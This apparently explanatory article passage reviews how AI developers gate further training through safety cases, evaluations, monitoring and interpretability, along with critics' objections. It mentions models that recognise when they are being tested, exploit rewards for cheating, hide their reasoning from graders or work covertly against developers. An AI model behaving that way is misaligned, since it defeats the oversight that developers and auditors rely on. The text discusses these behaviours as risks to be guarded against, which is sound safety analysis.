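OpenAI's decisions about continuing training are closer to that harder case. In August it put its largest planned reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run on hold to collect more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs and evaluations of the model's behaviour and safeguards. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published a month earlier, described failures that the company's existing tests had missed in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI responded with new tests, better alignment and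 closer monitoring.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation and doubted that such cases could easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

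The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out some of the guidelines. Developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating, and store records of the model's actions where the model can't alter them. They should measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which they will not proceed further. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's chain of thought, since training might otherwise teach the model to hide its reasoning. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment.

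The highlights thezvi lists from the guidelines include behavioural evaluations, worst-case stress tests, containment, monitoring and investigations into the causes of misalignment. None of them requires developers to explain the model's mechanisms, although interpretability could help with several.

In November OpenAI gave access to some of its internal resources to four outside organisations, including Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work is useful, but it isn't a test that a model has to pass.

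Apollo Research's assignment is closer to what Hubinger had in mind. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to work covertly against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. The first claim concerns why the model turned out as it did, and assessors can examine training data as well as behaviour. Critics, including three former OpenAI safety researchers, object that this falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

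### Earlier ambitions and the newest proposals

Developers once expected interpretability to have a larger role. When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it suggested that models at the fourth safety level might require researchers to use interpretability to show mechanistically that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically, which no one yet knew how to do. By May 2025 the policy called for a broader "affirmative case" that the developer of a highly autonomous model had identified the risks from misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. This case could include evidence from interpretability but didn't have to.

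Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and published risk reports. It also dropped its commitment to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. A gap in understanding a model is therefore less likely, on its own, to halt its development.

Dario Amodei set a more specific target in April 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Interpretability still looks far from meeting it. The work on Sonnet 4.5 made real progress by detecting an important problem before release, but researchers found it partly because the model kept remarking on the tests. In AuditBench, where the hidden behaviours were less obvious, tools that used a model's internals helped modestly with the easiest versions and little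 with the rest.

The newest proposals focus on whether people can monitor a model. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. OpenAI assesses how well a model can be monitored by how reliably monitors detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions, so a company could meet such criteria without knowing how the model works.

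OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*), where *n* = *N*.

A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/4 every time has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A requirement that gets stricter as perplexity falls could therefore stay the same while a model became much more dangerous.

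Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to making progress depend on safety cases. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies could carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Westover adds that dangerous deployments are only one of the risks, since someone could steal a company's discoveries before it released anything.

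Hubinger acknowledged this gap in 2023, and the companies' proposals haven't closed it. Auditors could still reject a model that failed its tests as plainly as GPT-6.1 Astra did. They would find it much harder to judge a highly capable model that had passed every test, because neither they nor its developer could say what further evidence would be enough to trust it.
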